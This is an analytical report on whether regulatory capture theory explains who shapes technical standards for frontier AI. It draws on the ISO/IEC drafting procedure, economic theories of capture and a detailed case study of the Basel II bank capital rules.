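# Which Interests Shape Technical Standards for Frontier AI Systems

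## What technical standards for frontier AI are and who writes them

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or methods for common and repeated use. Standards exist for railway track widths, shipping container sizes and gas stove safety. Over the past decade, committees, governments and companies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence, and lately for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Standards for them cover how to test them for dangerous abilities, what to document about them and how to protect them from theft.

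Most standards are voluntary when they first appear, but lawmakers rely on them because a statute can require adequate testing and leave others to define what that is. The people who define it hold some power over the companies that the law covers, and many of them work for those companies, which have much of the expertise. This creates a risk of what economists and political scientists call regulatory capture, in which rules are steered towards the interests of the regulated and away from the public interest. How well capture theory explains AI standards depends partly on what counts as a standard.

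### A narrow definition and a broad one

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) places standards between social norms and government regulation. A standard is more explicit than a norm, and unlike a regulation, it binds nobody until a law adopts it. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), accounted for about 80 percent of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote.

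ISO and IEC define a standard narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). A company's safety policy meets neither condition, and neither does a test that a research group posts online, even if many people use it.

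Büthe and Mattli later proposed a wider definition, in which standards are rules established by expert bodies that prescribe, in law or only in practice, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. Roberts and Ziosi did not use this definition in their study because it covers too many kinds of document. The wider definition suits frontier AI better because most of the existing rules are codes of practice, government guidance and frameworks that companies wrote for themselves, and the narrow definition would exclude most of them. From here on, this report uses "standard" in the broad sense, and "standards body" to mean any organisation, public or private, that drafts and approves standards by a set procedure. Company frameworks are a borderline case even under the broad definition, since no outside body has to approve them.

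Standards also differ in what they regulate. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) separates technical standards in the strict sense, such as a file format or a test procedure, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should assign responsibilities and handle risk. It adds that a product can become a standard without a committee, because everyone uses it. Its example is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing on its chips, which was for a time nearly indispensable for training advanced models.

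### Why safety standards need a push

Abbott and Snidal (2000) sorted the problems that standards address by the kind of game the parties are playing and by whether the problem comes from technology or public policy, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four types to AI.

| Problem | Familiar case | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical interconnection: parts must fit together | Railway gauge | Moving models and data between cloud services |
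| Transactions: parties need common terms | Standard contracts | Licences for sharing models and datasets |
| Physical externalities: one party's conduct harms others | Pollution | Safety testing and information security |
| Policy externalities: one jurisdiction's law affects firms elsewhere | Firms outside the EU following EU rules | Risk frameworks that several countries can accept |

Interconnection is a coordination game. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2016) studies the conversion of 13,000 miles of track in the American South to the standard gauge. The railways made the change between May 31 and June 1, 1886, joining the region to the national network. Once the tracks match, no railway gains by going back, so no inspector is needed to enforce the standard.

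Safety is closer to a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run a safety test. Each test costs the developer that runs it 3 and is worth 2 to both developers, because an accident at either company would damage trust in both. If both test, each ends up 1 ahead (2 + 2 − 3). If only one tests, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. If neither tests, both get 0. Whatever its rival does, a developer is better off by 1 if it skips the test, so both skip it and miss the gain. This calculation leaves out the public, which would bear much of the harm from an accident.

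Roberts and Ziosi argue that safety standards typically need an outside incentive, whether regulatory, reputational or commercial. Their 50 interviews with AI standards experts support this view. Interviewees described low uptake of international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Nobody publishes adoption data, so this evidence rests on insiders' impressions.

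### How a voluntary document gains force

The clearest way for a standard to gain force is for a law to refer to it. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that voluntary criteria can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. Australia is planning something similar. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety and Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government announced on November 10 that it would legislate mandatory protections through its "AI Standards", with a new regulator and significant penalties, but it has not yet published a bill. Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on them where they can, with broad exceptions.

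The European Union has a more indirect method, the presumption of conformity, which Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe in detail. It runs as follows:

1. A law sets "essential requirements" in general terms, for instance that a high-risk AI system must be accurate and robust.
2. The European Commission asks one or more of the European standards bodies to write standards that fill in the detail.
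3. The standards body drafts and approves them, and the EU generally publishes the references in its Official Journal. They are now harmonised standards.
4. Authorities presume that a product which follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. The maker can then put the CE mark on it and sell it across the EU.

A company may ignore the harmonised standard and prove its compliance some other way, but that is slower and costs more. Under the EU's AI Act, some providers of high-risk systems can also avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that in practice manufacturers have little choice but to follow them. They also argue that no technical standard can certify that a system does not violate a fundamental right, because that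 depends on context and is ultimately for a judge to decide.

An auditor can certify that a company meets a standard, and the company can show the certificate to buyers. Certification has most effect where a few large buyers insist on it, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI has such buyers, because the same model serves customers in every sector. Their interviewees also said that developers keep changing their models, so a certificate for a model may soon lose its value. Certifying the organisation instead may work better. Procurement is simpler, because a government agency or a large firm can make compliance with a standard a condition of the contract.

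Courts can also use standards in negligence cases, where a judge asks whether the defendant took reasonable care and can compare its conduct with a published standard. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* predicts that outside audits against a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies would help courts tell recklessness from a true accident, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. American courts have long been free to find that an entire industry's customary practice was too lax, so following a standard is evidence of due care but doesn't guarantee that a defendant will win.

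### The authors

ISO and IEC are private organisations made up of national members, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. AI standards also come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose participants are disproportionately American. In Europe the recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act. Government institutes such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI safety institutes of several countries publish risk frameworks and testing guidance. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from companies and civil society.

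Industry groups write standards too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, issues technical reports, and the engineering consortium MLCommons builds benchmarks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are also planning a standards body modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027.

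### One clause from proposal to approval

A hypothetical clause might require a developer to test, before release, whether its model can break into 100 practice computer networks without human help, and to withhold the model if it succeeds on more than 20. The current edition of the joint ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure for getting such a clause into an international standard from SC 42, which has 45 participating countries.

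1. Proposal. A company cannot submit the clause itself. It has to persuade a national standards body, another committee or one of the few other parties with the right to propose. The proposer nominates a project leader and normally supplies a first draft or an outline, so the choice to test for break-ins at all, and the opening figure of 20, may come from a single party. Approval takes two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of those in favour must supply experts. Abstentions do not count: if 15 of the 45 members abstain, 20 votes are enough.

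2. Preparation. A working group now writes the text. ISO, in its short guide to voting, describes the group's members as independent experts and not national delegates, though in most cases an employer in the industry pays for their time. They settle what "without human help" means, how many attempts the model gets and who runs the test. Any of these can matter more than the threshold, since a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the tenth.

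3. Committee stage. National bodies comment for at least eight weeks and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide which interests are important in this sense. If a consumer group finds 20 break-ins far too many, they can record the objection and carry on, and the group's remedy is an appeal. The chair can also skip this stage if the experts already agree.

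4. Enquiry. All national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if technical comments come with it. ISO is among the bodies that open drafts to public comment, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, and for many outsiders this is the first sight of the text. The working group can still change the clause in response.

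5. Approval. National bodies have six weeks to vote yes or no on the final draft, under the same thresholds. Nobody can make a technical change any more. A draft that passed the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication.

Büthe and Mattli stress that this procedure rarely reopens settled points, which favours those who arrive early. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers and experts at manufacturing firms in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. Most firms rated being involved, and being involved early, as important or very important to their success in changing a standard, above any other reason. The firms were describing their own success, in industries such as chemicals and steel, but those that took part more often also reported getting their way more often.

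The final standard might omit the figure of 20. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that the established bodies are too slow to write detailed tests for frontier models. They propose that these bodies standardise general procedures and leave the specifics to industry consortia and AI safety institutes. The clause would then require a developer to set a threshold and justify it. The number would instead appear in a benchmark document or the developer's own framework, and none of the votes above would apply to it.

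### Presence, influence and benefit

Arguments about who shapes standards often conflate who is present, who changes the text and who benefits from the result. Presence is the easiest to observe, at least where a body publishes its membership, but it is a poor guide to influence. A list of participants doesn't show how much time each one can spend on the work. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

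Showing that a party influenced a standard requires comparing what it asked for with the final text. This is hard for outsiders because many standards bodies do not disclose who proposed or drafted a standard. Even a clear match proves little if the committee would have written the same text without the party's request.

A standard can benefit the firms that ask for it, but it can also benefit people who neither sat on the committee nor wrote the text. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met, on the ground that Japanese snow was different. The country's young ski industry had requested the standard and gained from it. During the great fire of Baltimore, by contrast, fire crews from as far away as New York stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A national hose standard would have helped thousands of residents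 who had never heard of a standards committee, and it might also have suited the hose makers. Industry can therefore fill a committee and write most of its text without capturing it. Anyone alleging capture must also show that the text serves the regulated companies at the public's expense.

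## What capture theory predicts: from Stigler in 1971 to the Basel bank rules

Capture theory starts from the idea that when a rule would cost a few companies a lot and help many people a little, the companies have much more reason to organise. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and most later work on capture builds on his explanation.

### Concentrated stakes and diffuse ones

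Suppose a standard would require five AI developers to each run a $40 million test, and the added safety is worth $5 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $500 million and the firms would lose $200 million, for a net benefit of $300 million. If a $10 million lobbying campaign would defeat the requirement, any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $30 million ahead.

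A rival campaign of the same size would cost the public 10 cents per person. But one person's 10 cents makes no visible difference to the result, and people who don't contribute still get the $5 of extra safety if the campaign succeeds, so most will not send the money. Most will never hear of the test, because finding out about it takes more than $5 worth of their time.

Olson accepted that large groups sometimes organise. A trade union can make membership a condition of a job, and an association can offer insurance or a journal to dues-paying members. Some people also give to causes out of conviction. But five companies with $40 million each at stake can organise without the kind of compulsion or member benefits that a group with small, scattered stakes needs.

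In a 1971 article, George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied similar reasoning to regulators. Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, points out that others had already used economics to study politics, and that Stigler's contribution was to apply it to regulation. Stigler attacked what he called the "idealistic view" that regulation advances the public interest. He argued that an industry wants things only the state can provide, such as limits on new competitors, while politicians want votes and money, so the industry tends to get the regulation it wants.

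In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks most directly. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, as a regulator serving the public would have done.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, contrasted capture theory with the public interest theory, in which the public demands that government correct market failures and regulators respond. He used the term "capture" but called it a poor one. The word suggests that an agency starts out honest and comes under the industry's control later, whereas in Stigler's account, industries often got the rules they wanted from the beginning.

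In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its benefits and its costs fall on a few parties or on many, and argued that each combination has its own kind of politics.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Barriers to new airlines, which protected existing carriers at passengers' expense |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules in the 1960s |
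| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Railways against truck owners over weight limits |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Social Security, which most workers pay for and most eventually draw |

Stigler's theory fits client politics best. The hypothetical AI test belongs under entrepreneurial politics, since its costs fall on five firms and its benefits go to everyone. Wilson thought such rules could pass when somebody took up the public's cause, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for car safety. Although American car makers were few, rich and well organised, Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

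### Strict rules and weak ones

Scholars use "capture" to describe two opposite outcomes, according to *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?* (Pagliari, 2012). Usually they mean that costly rules are missing or too weak to protect the public. But market leaders may also welcome strict rules that drive out competitors and keep new ones from entering.

The $40 million test could hurt or help the incumbents. It would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.4 percent of a year's sales, while a start-up that has raised $60 million would have to spend two-thirds of that money on it. If the requirement keeps out a rival that would have cost each of the five incumbents $50 million in profit, each is $10 million better off with the test, and all five should lobby for it.

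If a lenient standard and a strict one both count as evidence of capture, the theory cannot be tested. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing what the firms asked for before looking at what they got.

The idea that incumbents use regulation to build barriers may also be dated. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which they edited, Moss and Carpenter find it increasingly hard to reconcile with reality, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. Agencies that regulate a single industry have become far less common. Frontier AI is hard to place because its standards have a similar purpose to health and safety rules, but only a handful of firms have to follow them, as in the industries Stigler had in mind.

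Firms can also concede on the text of a rule and weaken it later, during implementation. Pagliari cites the political economist Andrew Walter, who considers the implementation of financial rules more opaque and drawn out than their drafting, and therefore easier for organised interests to influence. Firms that expect to soften a rule at that stage may not fight hard over its wording. A strict AI standard with no outside auditor could come about in this way, so a standard's wording alone is incomplete evidence of how much firms influenced it.

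### Mattli and Woods on supply and demand

Stigler's theory doesn't explain cases like car safety. In *The Politics of Global Regulation*, Mattli and Woods (2009) argued that whether capture happens depends on the supply of regulation and the demand for it. They were writing about international rules, where they thought capture was easiest because the press and public officials watch global bodies less closely than domestic ones.

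Supply means the institutional setting in which people draft, implement, monitor and enforce rules. A limited setting is exclusive, closed and secretive, like a private club. An extensive setting has open forums, due process, several points of access and some oversight of the rule makers.

Demand means organised pressure for change from those whom the existing rules harm. Mattli and Woods set three conditions for it to be broad enough to matter:

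- Information. The people affected must know what capture costs them. They often learn it from a disaster or a scandal.
- Entrepreneurs. Somebody has to give them technical expertise, money and an organisation to work through. This can be a public official or a private party, for instance a foundation or a company that would gain from the change.
- Shared ideas. The members of the coalition must agree on how to regulate. If one group wants mandatory tests, another wants licences and another wants to make developers liable in court, the industry faces three weak demands instead of a strong one.

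Combining supply and demand gives four outcomes.

| | Narrow demand | Broad demand |
|---|---|---|
| Limited supply | Capture | Capture, though the dominant firms may have to make concessions |
| Extensive supply | Capture in practice, despite a fair procedure | Rules in the common interest |

Mattli and Woods's most distinctive claim is that an open venue is not enough to prevent capture when demand is narrow. Many legal scholars had hoped that publishing drafts, inviting comments, giving reasons and allowing appeals would be enough. A committee might post the $40 million test for comment and answer every letter. The five developers each send engineers, test data and replacement wording, while two charities send a page of concerns. The committee can treat all seven fairly and still end up with the developers' text, because almost nobody else has supplied any.

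After the crisis of 2007, a coalition of American civil society groups prevailed over a far richer industry and helped to win a new federal regulator for consumer finance. Kastner (2016), in *The Power of Weak Interests in Financial Reforms*, attributes the result to broad coalition-building and to influential allies inside and outside Congress who wanted the same policy. In related work, *Transnational Civil Society and Financial Regulation*, Kastner argues that capture theories cannot explain why consumer protection became so prominent in the reforms after the crisis. That is a fair objection to Stigler but a weaker one to Mattli and Woods, because the crisis had shown people how lax rules harmed them, and the coalition had both elite allies and a common goal. However, the groups won in a legislature, where politicians need votes, and a technical committee has no elected members for a coalition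 to recruit.

The theory's four boxes are hard to apply because many venues are open at one stage and closed at another. The ISO procedure, for instance, opens to public comment only after a working group has written the text. Bazin (2010), in a review also titled *The Politics of Global Regulation*, complains that Mattli and Woods say too little about what an institution is. Without a clearer definition, two researchers could classify the same committee differently and reach opposite verdicts on the theory.

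Another problem is how to recognise the common interest. According to Bazin, the book compares three schools of thought, which it labels idealist, rejectionist and proceduralist. For a proceduralist, roughly, the public interest is whatever a fair and inclusive process arrives at. An inclusive process would then serve the public by definition, and the prediction could not be wrong. Testing it requires a measure of the public interest that does not depend on who took part.

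### The advantage of arriving early

Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, accepts most of this framework but objects that Mattli and Woods compare settings as if all the parties arrived at the same time. In practice, some groups take part for years before others know that anything is happening, and Lall argues that the early groups have an influence that neither openness nor broad demand can fully explain.

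Lall argues that alternatives become harder to adopt once regulators have spent months developing one approach and firms have begun to build systems around it. Latecomers must then show that their idea is better by enough to justify throwing away that work. Lall limits the argument to rules that no legislature can effectively reject afterwards.

According to Lall, the groups that arrive early are those with the best information about the regulators' agenda, usually through personal contacts. Lall distinguishes this advantage from wealth, noting that the five American banks with the most influence on the Basel II bank rules held only 36 percent of the country's deposits. This is poor evidence for the distinction, because five banks that hold more than a third of the country's deposits are wealthy.

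*Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, a later article by Lall, gives a fuller mechanism. In Lall's account, regulators need specialists because the subject is complex, and in finance many of the best ones work for the largest firms. Regulators and these specialists get to know each other outside formal meetings, so the firms' experts hear about new projects first and often help to write the early papers. Those papers can run to hundreds of pages, which makes regulators reluctant to start again. Lall expects such networks wherever rules require a lot of expertise and few parties have it, and gives chemicals, pharmaceuticals and information technology as examples. Frontier AI fits this description, although models of expert advice give other reasons why regulators might listen to the firms.

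### How the banks' own models entered Basel II

Lall's main test case is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that then represented 13 countries. The committee sets minimum levels of bank capital, which is largely shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank defaults. Capital makes banks safer, but it costs them more than borrowing, so they generally want to hold less of it.

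Under the committee's first accord, in 1988, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies and none for government bonds. A loan to a solid company required as much capital as a much riskier overdraft, so a bank could take on more risk without holding more capital. In 1998 the committee announced a revision, Basel II, which was meant to at least maintain the overall level of capital, improve competitive equality between banks, and cover risks more comprehensively.

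The large banks, however, wanted regulators to let them use their own models to measure the risk of their loans. Their lobby, the Institute of International Finance in Washington, had argued for this since November 1997. In simplified terms, if a bank's model rated a loan half as risky as the old rule assumed, the bank would need $4 of capital instead of $8.

Lall traces how this proposal became the rule. At the conference in September 1998 where the committee set out its plans, economists from the Bank of England reported "significant hurdles" to using the banks' ratings, since outsiders could not easily see how the banks produced them. Two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in only a few paragraphs. In February 2000 the institute published a report defending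 the models, and it also lobbied the committee privately. By the middle of that year every committee member had come to support the idea, and the committee's working group on credit risk was working informally with the institute on the details. The second draft, in 2001, described the models approach at length.

The committee met in private four times a year and kept no public record of who attended or which outsiders it consulted. The institute didn't need such a record because it had personal ties to the committee. A former committee chairman had helped found the institute, and William McDonough, who chaired the committee from 1998 to 2003, was a close friend of the institute's managing director. Before the negotiations opened, the institute had set up its own steering committee to advise the regulators on the new accord.

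Smaller banks learned about the models from the second draft. The vice-president of an association of American community banks recalled that by then the approach was "already set in stone". Community banks and Japanese regional banks objected that only the largest institutions could afford the models, and the central banks of India and China raised similar concerns. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The committee made only minor changes to this part of the accord before publishing the final text in 2004.

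The same thing happened with securities backed by pools of loans. The committee's first draft gave those with the top credit rating a risk weight of 20 percent, or $1.60 of capital for every $100. A lobby for the securitisation industry complained that this was excessive for banks using their own models. By 2004 the weight for those banks had fallen to 7 percent, or 56 cents, while banks on the standard approach still had to hold $1.60. Rated securities of this kind caused some of the largest losses in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

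Basel II had consultation rounds, published drafts and official impact studies, but none of these led the committee to drop the models once it had adopted them. This supports Lall's argument about timing, but it is also consistent with Mattli and Woods's theory, which doesn't depend on timing, because the venue was closed and the small banks were poorly organised. Basel II can't separate the two theories because it had no latecomers who were rich and united, and no early participants who were neither.

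### Who gained from Basel II

Lall uses an official impact study to argue that the accord favoured large banks over small ones. Lall reports that required capital would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks on the advanced models and rise by 1.7 percent for those on the standard approach. Both figures appear in the Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006), but they do not describe large banks on one side and small banks on the other. The study gave these changes in required capital:

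| Banks | Standard approach | Advanced models | Approach each bank was most likely to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in the committee's member countries | +1.7% | −7.1% | −6.8% |
| Smaller, in the committee's member countries | −1.3% | −26.7% | −11.3% |
| Smaller, in eight other countries outside Europe | +38.2% | −1.0% | +19.5% |

The 26.7 percent fall is for smaller banks and is based on data from only 12 of them. The 1.7 percent rise is for large banks using the standard approach, but none of the large banks from member countries in the study planned to use it. In member countries, smaller banks on average expected a bigger reduction than large ones, partly because they lent more to households.

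The claim that small banks lost is therefore weaker than Lall presents it, but it still has some support. The study included no small American banks, and American community banks were among the loudest critics. It also shows a steep rise in capital requirements for smaller banks in countries such as India and Brazil, which had no seat on the committee, although the sample was small and the committee warned that it might not be representative. In the committee's comparison of large banks' results, requirements were 13.3 percent lower with a basic version of the internal models than with the standard approach, and the advanced version reduced them by a further 5.1 percent.

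Lall's claim about total capital is better supported. The committee had promised at least to maintain the level of capital, but its own study showed requirements falling for both large and smaller banks in its member countries. An earlier study of American banks found an average drop of 15.5 percent. The committee attributed some of the reduction to good economic conditions when the banks supplied their data, but could not say how much.

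The next agreement, Basel III, shows how demand can change the result. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took up bank capital and ordered the committee to tighten its rules. The committee published strict proposals in December 2009. Then growth returned, public attention faded, and the committee worked out the details in its usual closed meetings. The Institute of International Finance warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the main rich economies by 3.1 percent by 2015. An official study put the loss at 0.38 percent over five years. The committee nevertheless relaxed its liquidity rules, set a lenient limit on borrowing that let banks hold assets worth 33 times their core capital, and delayed much of the package. Industry had lobbied for weaker rules on each of these points.

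Lall counts Basel III as a second failure, which seems too harsh. Basel III raised the minimum ratio for the best-quality capital from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, or 7 percent with an additional buffer, and defined capital more strictly, even though large banks disliked these changes. The result looks more like the concessions that Mattli and Woods expect when public demand is broad but the venue is closed.

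### What it takes to prove capture

After a disaster, people allege capture quickly. Carpenter and Moss, introducing the volume mentioned earlier, observe that commentators have blamed it for some of the worst human and environmental crises of recent times, and then for blocking reform afterwards. The two editors ask for more evidence than such accusations usually come with. Pagliari quotes their definition, in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry, at least partly through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser therefore has to establish three things:

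1. what the public interest required in the case at hand;
2. that the rule, or the way officials applied it, moved away from this and towards the industry;
3. that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.

A bad rule is not enough to show capture, since incompetence or chance can also produce one. Evidence that regulators relied on firms for information, or that some firms benefited from the result, is not enough either.

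Basel II passes parts of this test more easily than others. The committee stated its aims in advance, which provides a measure of the public interest that was not invented afterwards, and the fall in required capital clearly departed from one of those aims. The institute's letters and reports show what it wanted and what it did to get it. Causation is the weak point, because the old rule was crude and a regulator with no ties to the banks might have found their models attractive for that reason. *Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) examined the lobbying of the Basel Committee directly and reached a more qualified conclusion than Lall's, finding that private lobbyists had easy access to the committee but did not always influence it.

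The first part of the test will be harder to apply to AI. Pagliari notes that even in finance people disagree about the public interest, because stability and a steady supply of credit can conflict. A strict threshold for dangerous capabilities might prevent an accident or delay a useful medical model for no benefit, and nobody yet has the accident record needed to tell which is more likely.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss, as Pagliari reports them, find that it sometimes has no discernible effect and more often reduces the public benefit of regulation without destroying it. If industry influence has made a testing standard weaker than it should be but still better than none, the sensible course is to strengthen it, since abolishing it would make the public worse off.

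Groups other than the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. Pagliari mentions critics who think environmental groups captured the US Environmental Protection Agency, and contributors to the same volume who worry about capture by large corporate customers and politicians. In AI, developers are the obvious suspects because of their money and expertise, but a claim of capture needs the same proof when a safety charity pays the experts who write the first draft.

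### Four predictions for AI standards

Before reading the final text, anyone testing these theories on AI has to establish how open the venue was during drafting, which groups had organised and with what resources, and what each group asked for. For this purpose, a text favours frontier developers if it is closer to their requests than to other parties' on the disputed points. Judging whether it also harms the public requires separate evidence.

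1. Closed venues favour developers. A body that drafts in private, with little oversight, should produce standards close to what the developers wanted. It would count against this if such a body adopted a costly requirement over their objections when nobody outside was pressing for it. A concession after a public outcry would not, since Mattli and Woods expect some.

2. Open venues favour developers too, unless demand is broad. Published drafts and comment periods should make little difference if only the companies have the staff to use them. The counterexample would be an open committee where developers did nearly all the organised work and still lost on points that mattered to them. Good procedure would then have been enough by itself, as many legal scholars had hoped.

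3. Broad demand in an open venue yields rules in the public interest. The prediction fails if an informed, well-funded and united coalition takes part throughout and the text still follows the developers at the public's expense. The breadth of demand has to come from evidence such as budgets, attendance and joint proposals. A researcher who infers it from the outcome will always find the theory confirmed.

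4. Early participants keep their advantage. Where no legislature can reject the result, the parties that help with the first draft should get more of what they want than those that arrive for the public comments, and the main choices in that draft should survive. A late coalition that overturned one of those choices would be evidence against Lall. So would a small research group that helped to write the first draft and then lost its main provisions to a large developer that joined a year later, because money would then have counted for more than timing.

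## How standard setting differs from trade negotiation, 1979 to 2026

Trade agreements and technical standards both set rules that cross borders, and the same companies often have a stake in both. But a trade deal usually gives some businesses a reason to fight others, and it often needs a legislature's approval. An international standard seldom does either, so trade is a useful comparison for capture theory.

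### Diplomats and engineers

Governments send diplomats and trade officials to trade negotiations, whereas most participants in ISO and IEC are engineers from industry. Büthe and Mattli report the two organisations' own estimates that about 60,000 people were taking part in 2009, in more than 3,500 working groups. Governments had only a small role. In Büthe and Mattli's survey, 0.2 percent of American firms reported often asking the Department of Commerce to act for them over a standard, and 1.6 percent of European firms reported often asking a ministry.

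Trade officials can exchange concessions on unrelated subjects, so a country that makes a concession on cheese can ask for better terms on cars. ISO divides its work among more than 700 committees and subcommittees, so a delegate who dislikes a clause on testing AI models can't get it changed by offering a concession on screw threads. Experts can still trade wording within a document.

Committees in ISO and IEC have overruled objections that came without a technical reason. A trade negotiator can object that a proposal would cost their country's companies too much. In a standards committee, a party has to restate that objection as a technical argument, for example about measurement error, which is easier for parties that employ engineers.

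| | Trade negotiation | International standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Officials acting for governments | Experts, mostly from companies, working through national standards bodies |
| What they can exchange | Concessions on unrelated goods and services | Mostly wording within one document |
| How they decide | Each government must consent | Consensus in committee, then a large majority of national bodies |
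| What happens next | Often a vote in a legislature, and later disputes between governments | Publication, after which companies, buyers and lawmakers decide whether to use it |

### Exporters as a counter-lobby

Suppose removing a country's tariff on steel would save each of 100 million people $4 a year and cost its three steel makers $300 million. The public would gain $400 million, more than the steel makers would lose (leaving aside the government's lost revenue). As in Olson's account of collective action, the steel makers will lobby to keep the tariff and hardly anyone will lobby against them.

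Now suppose a foreign government offers to drop its tariff on tractors in return. The country's two tractor makers would gain $350 million from the deal, so they have at least as much reason to lobby as the steel makers. If they win, the public gets its $400 million without organising.

Congress set up something similar in 1934, when it let the president negotiate mutual tariff cuts with other countries. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in *Empowering Exporters* (1997) that this reciprocity gave American exporters a reason to lobby for lower tariffs at home.

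In the earlier example of an AI test that would cost five developers $200 million in total, no group obviously corresponds to the tractor makers. If a second country adopts the same test, it helps that country's public and hurts its developers, but it doesn't create a small group with a lot to gain in either country.

Testing companies are the closest counterpart to the exporters who gain from a trade deal. If they did all $200 million of the testing at a 10 percent profit margin, they would earn $20 million, a tenth of what the developers would lose. They would also profit as much from a useless test as from a good one. Insurers and corporate customers might want safer models too, but the standard-setting process does nothing to bring them in, whereas a tariff offer immediately gives particular exporters something to gain.

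Exporters have a reason to want common standards. American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, so makers of cars and air bags must go through at least two sets of tests. Büthe and Mattli cite an estimate that differing standards cost the United States $20 billion to $40 billion in lost sales in 1998. An AI developer that sells in 30 countries would likewise prefer one test to several, but it has no similar reason to want that test to be demanding.

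### When a legislature has to agree

Lall's condition, that arriving early matters only where no legislature can effectively reject the result, draws on a 1988 model by the political scientist Robert Putnam. In the model, negotiators bargain with each other and then need approval from their own side. A negotiator's "win-set" is the set of agreements that a majority at home would approve, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. If one legislature would accept any tariff up to 5 percent and the other any tariff of at least 3 percent, the negotiators have to settle on a tariff from 3 to 5 percent.

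Under these conditions a company can win a favourable clause in the first draft and lose it when its opponents reach the legislature. Lall therefore expects timing to matter little and the result to depend on supply and demand, as in Mattli and Woods's theory.

However, a vote gives legislators control only if they understand what they are voting on. Legislators usually had to endorse the Basel Committee's agreements also, but Lall argues that the rules were too technical for them to have any real control. A parliament that writes an AI testing standard into law could have the same problem if few members know what a limit of 20 break-ins would mean in practice.

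American trade policy often falls short of informed ratification too. Under the fast-track procedure, which Congress created in 1974, lawmakers vote yes or no on a trade agreement within a fixed period and cannot amend it. A member who objects to one clause must accept it or reject the whole agreement. Every agreement that reached a final vote this way has passed, although the House approved the one with Central America in 2005 by only 217 votes to 215. Presidents can also avoid the vote, as happened with the digital trade agreement with Japan that took effect in January 2020.

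Early access to drafts is unequal in trade negotiation as well. Negotiators keep their drafts confidential, but members of official advisory committees can read American proposals if they have security clearance. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 566 members of these committees and found that about 85 percent came from companies or trade associations. Labour and environmental groups had far fewer seats. This system resembles the Basel Committee as Lall describes it, where large banks learned of plans before anyone else.

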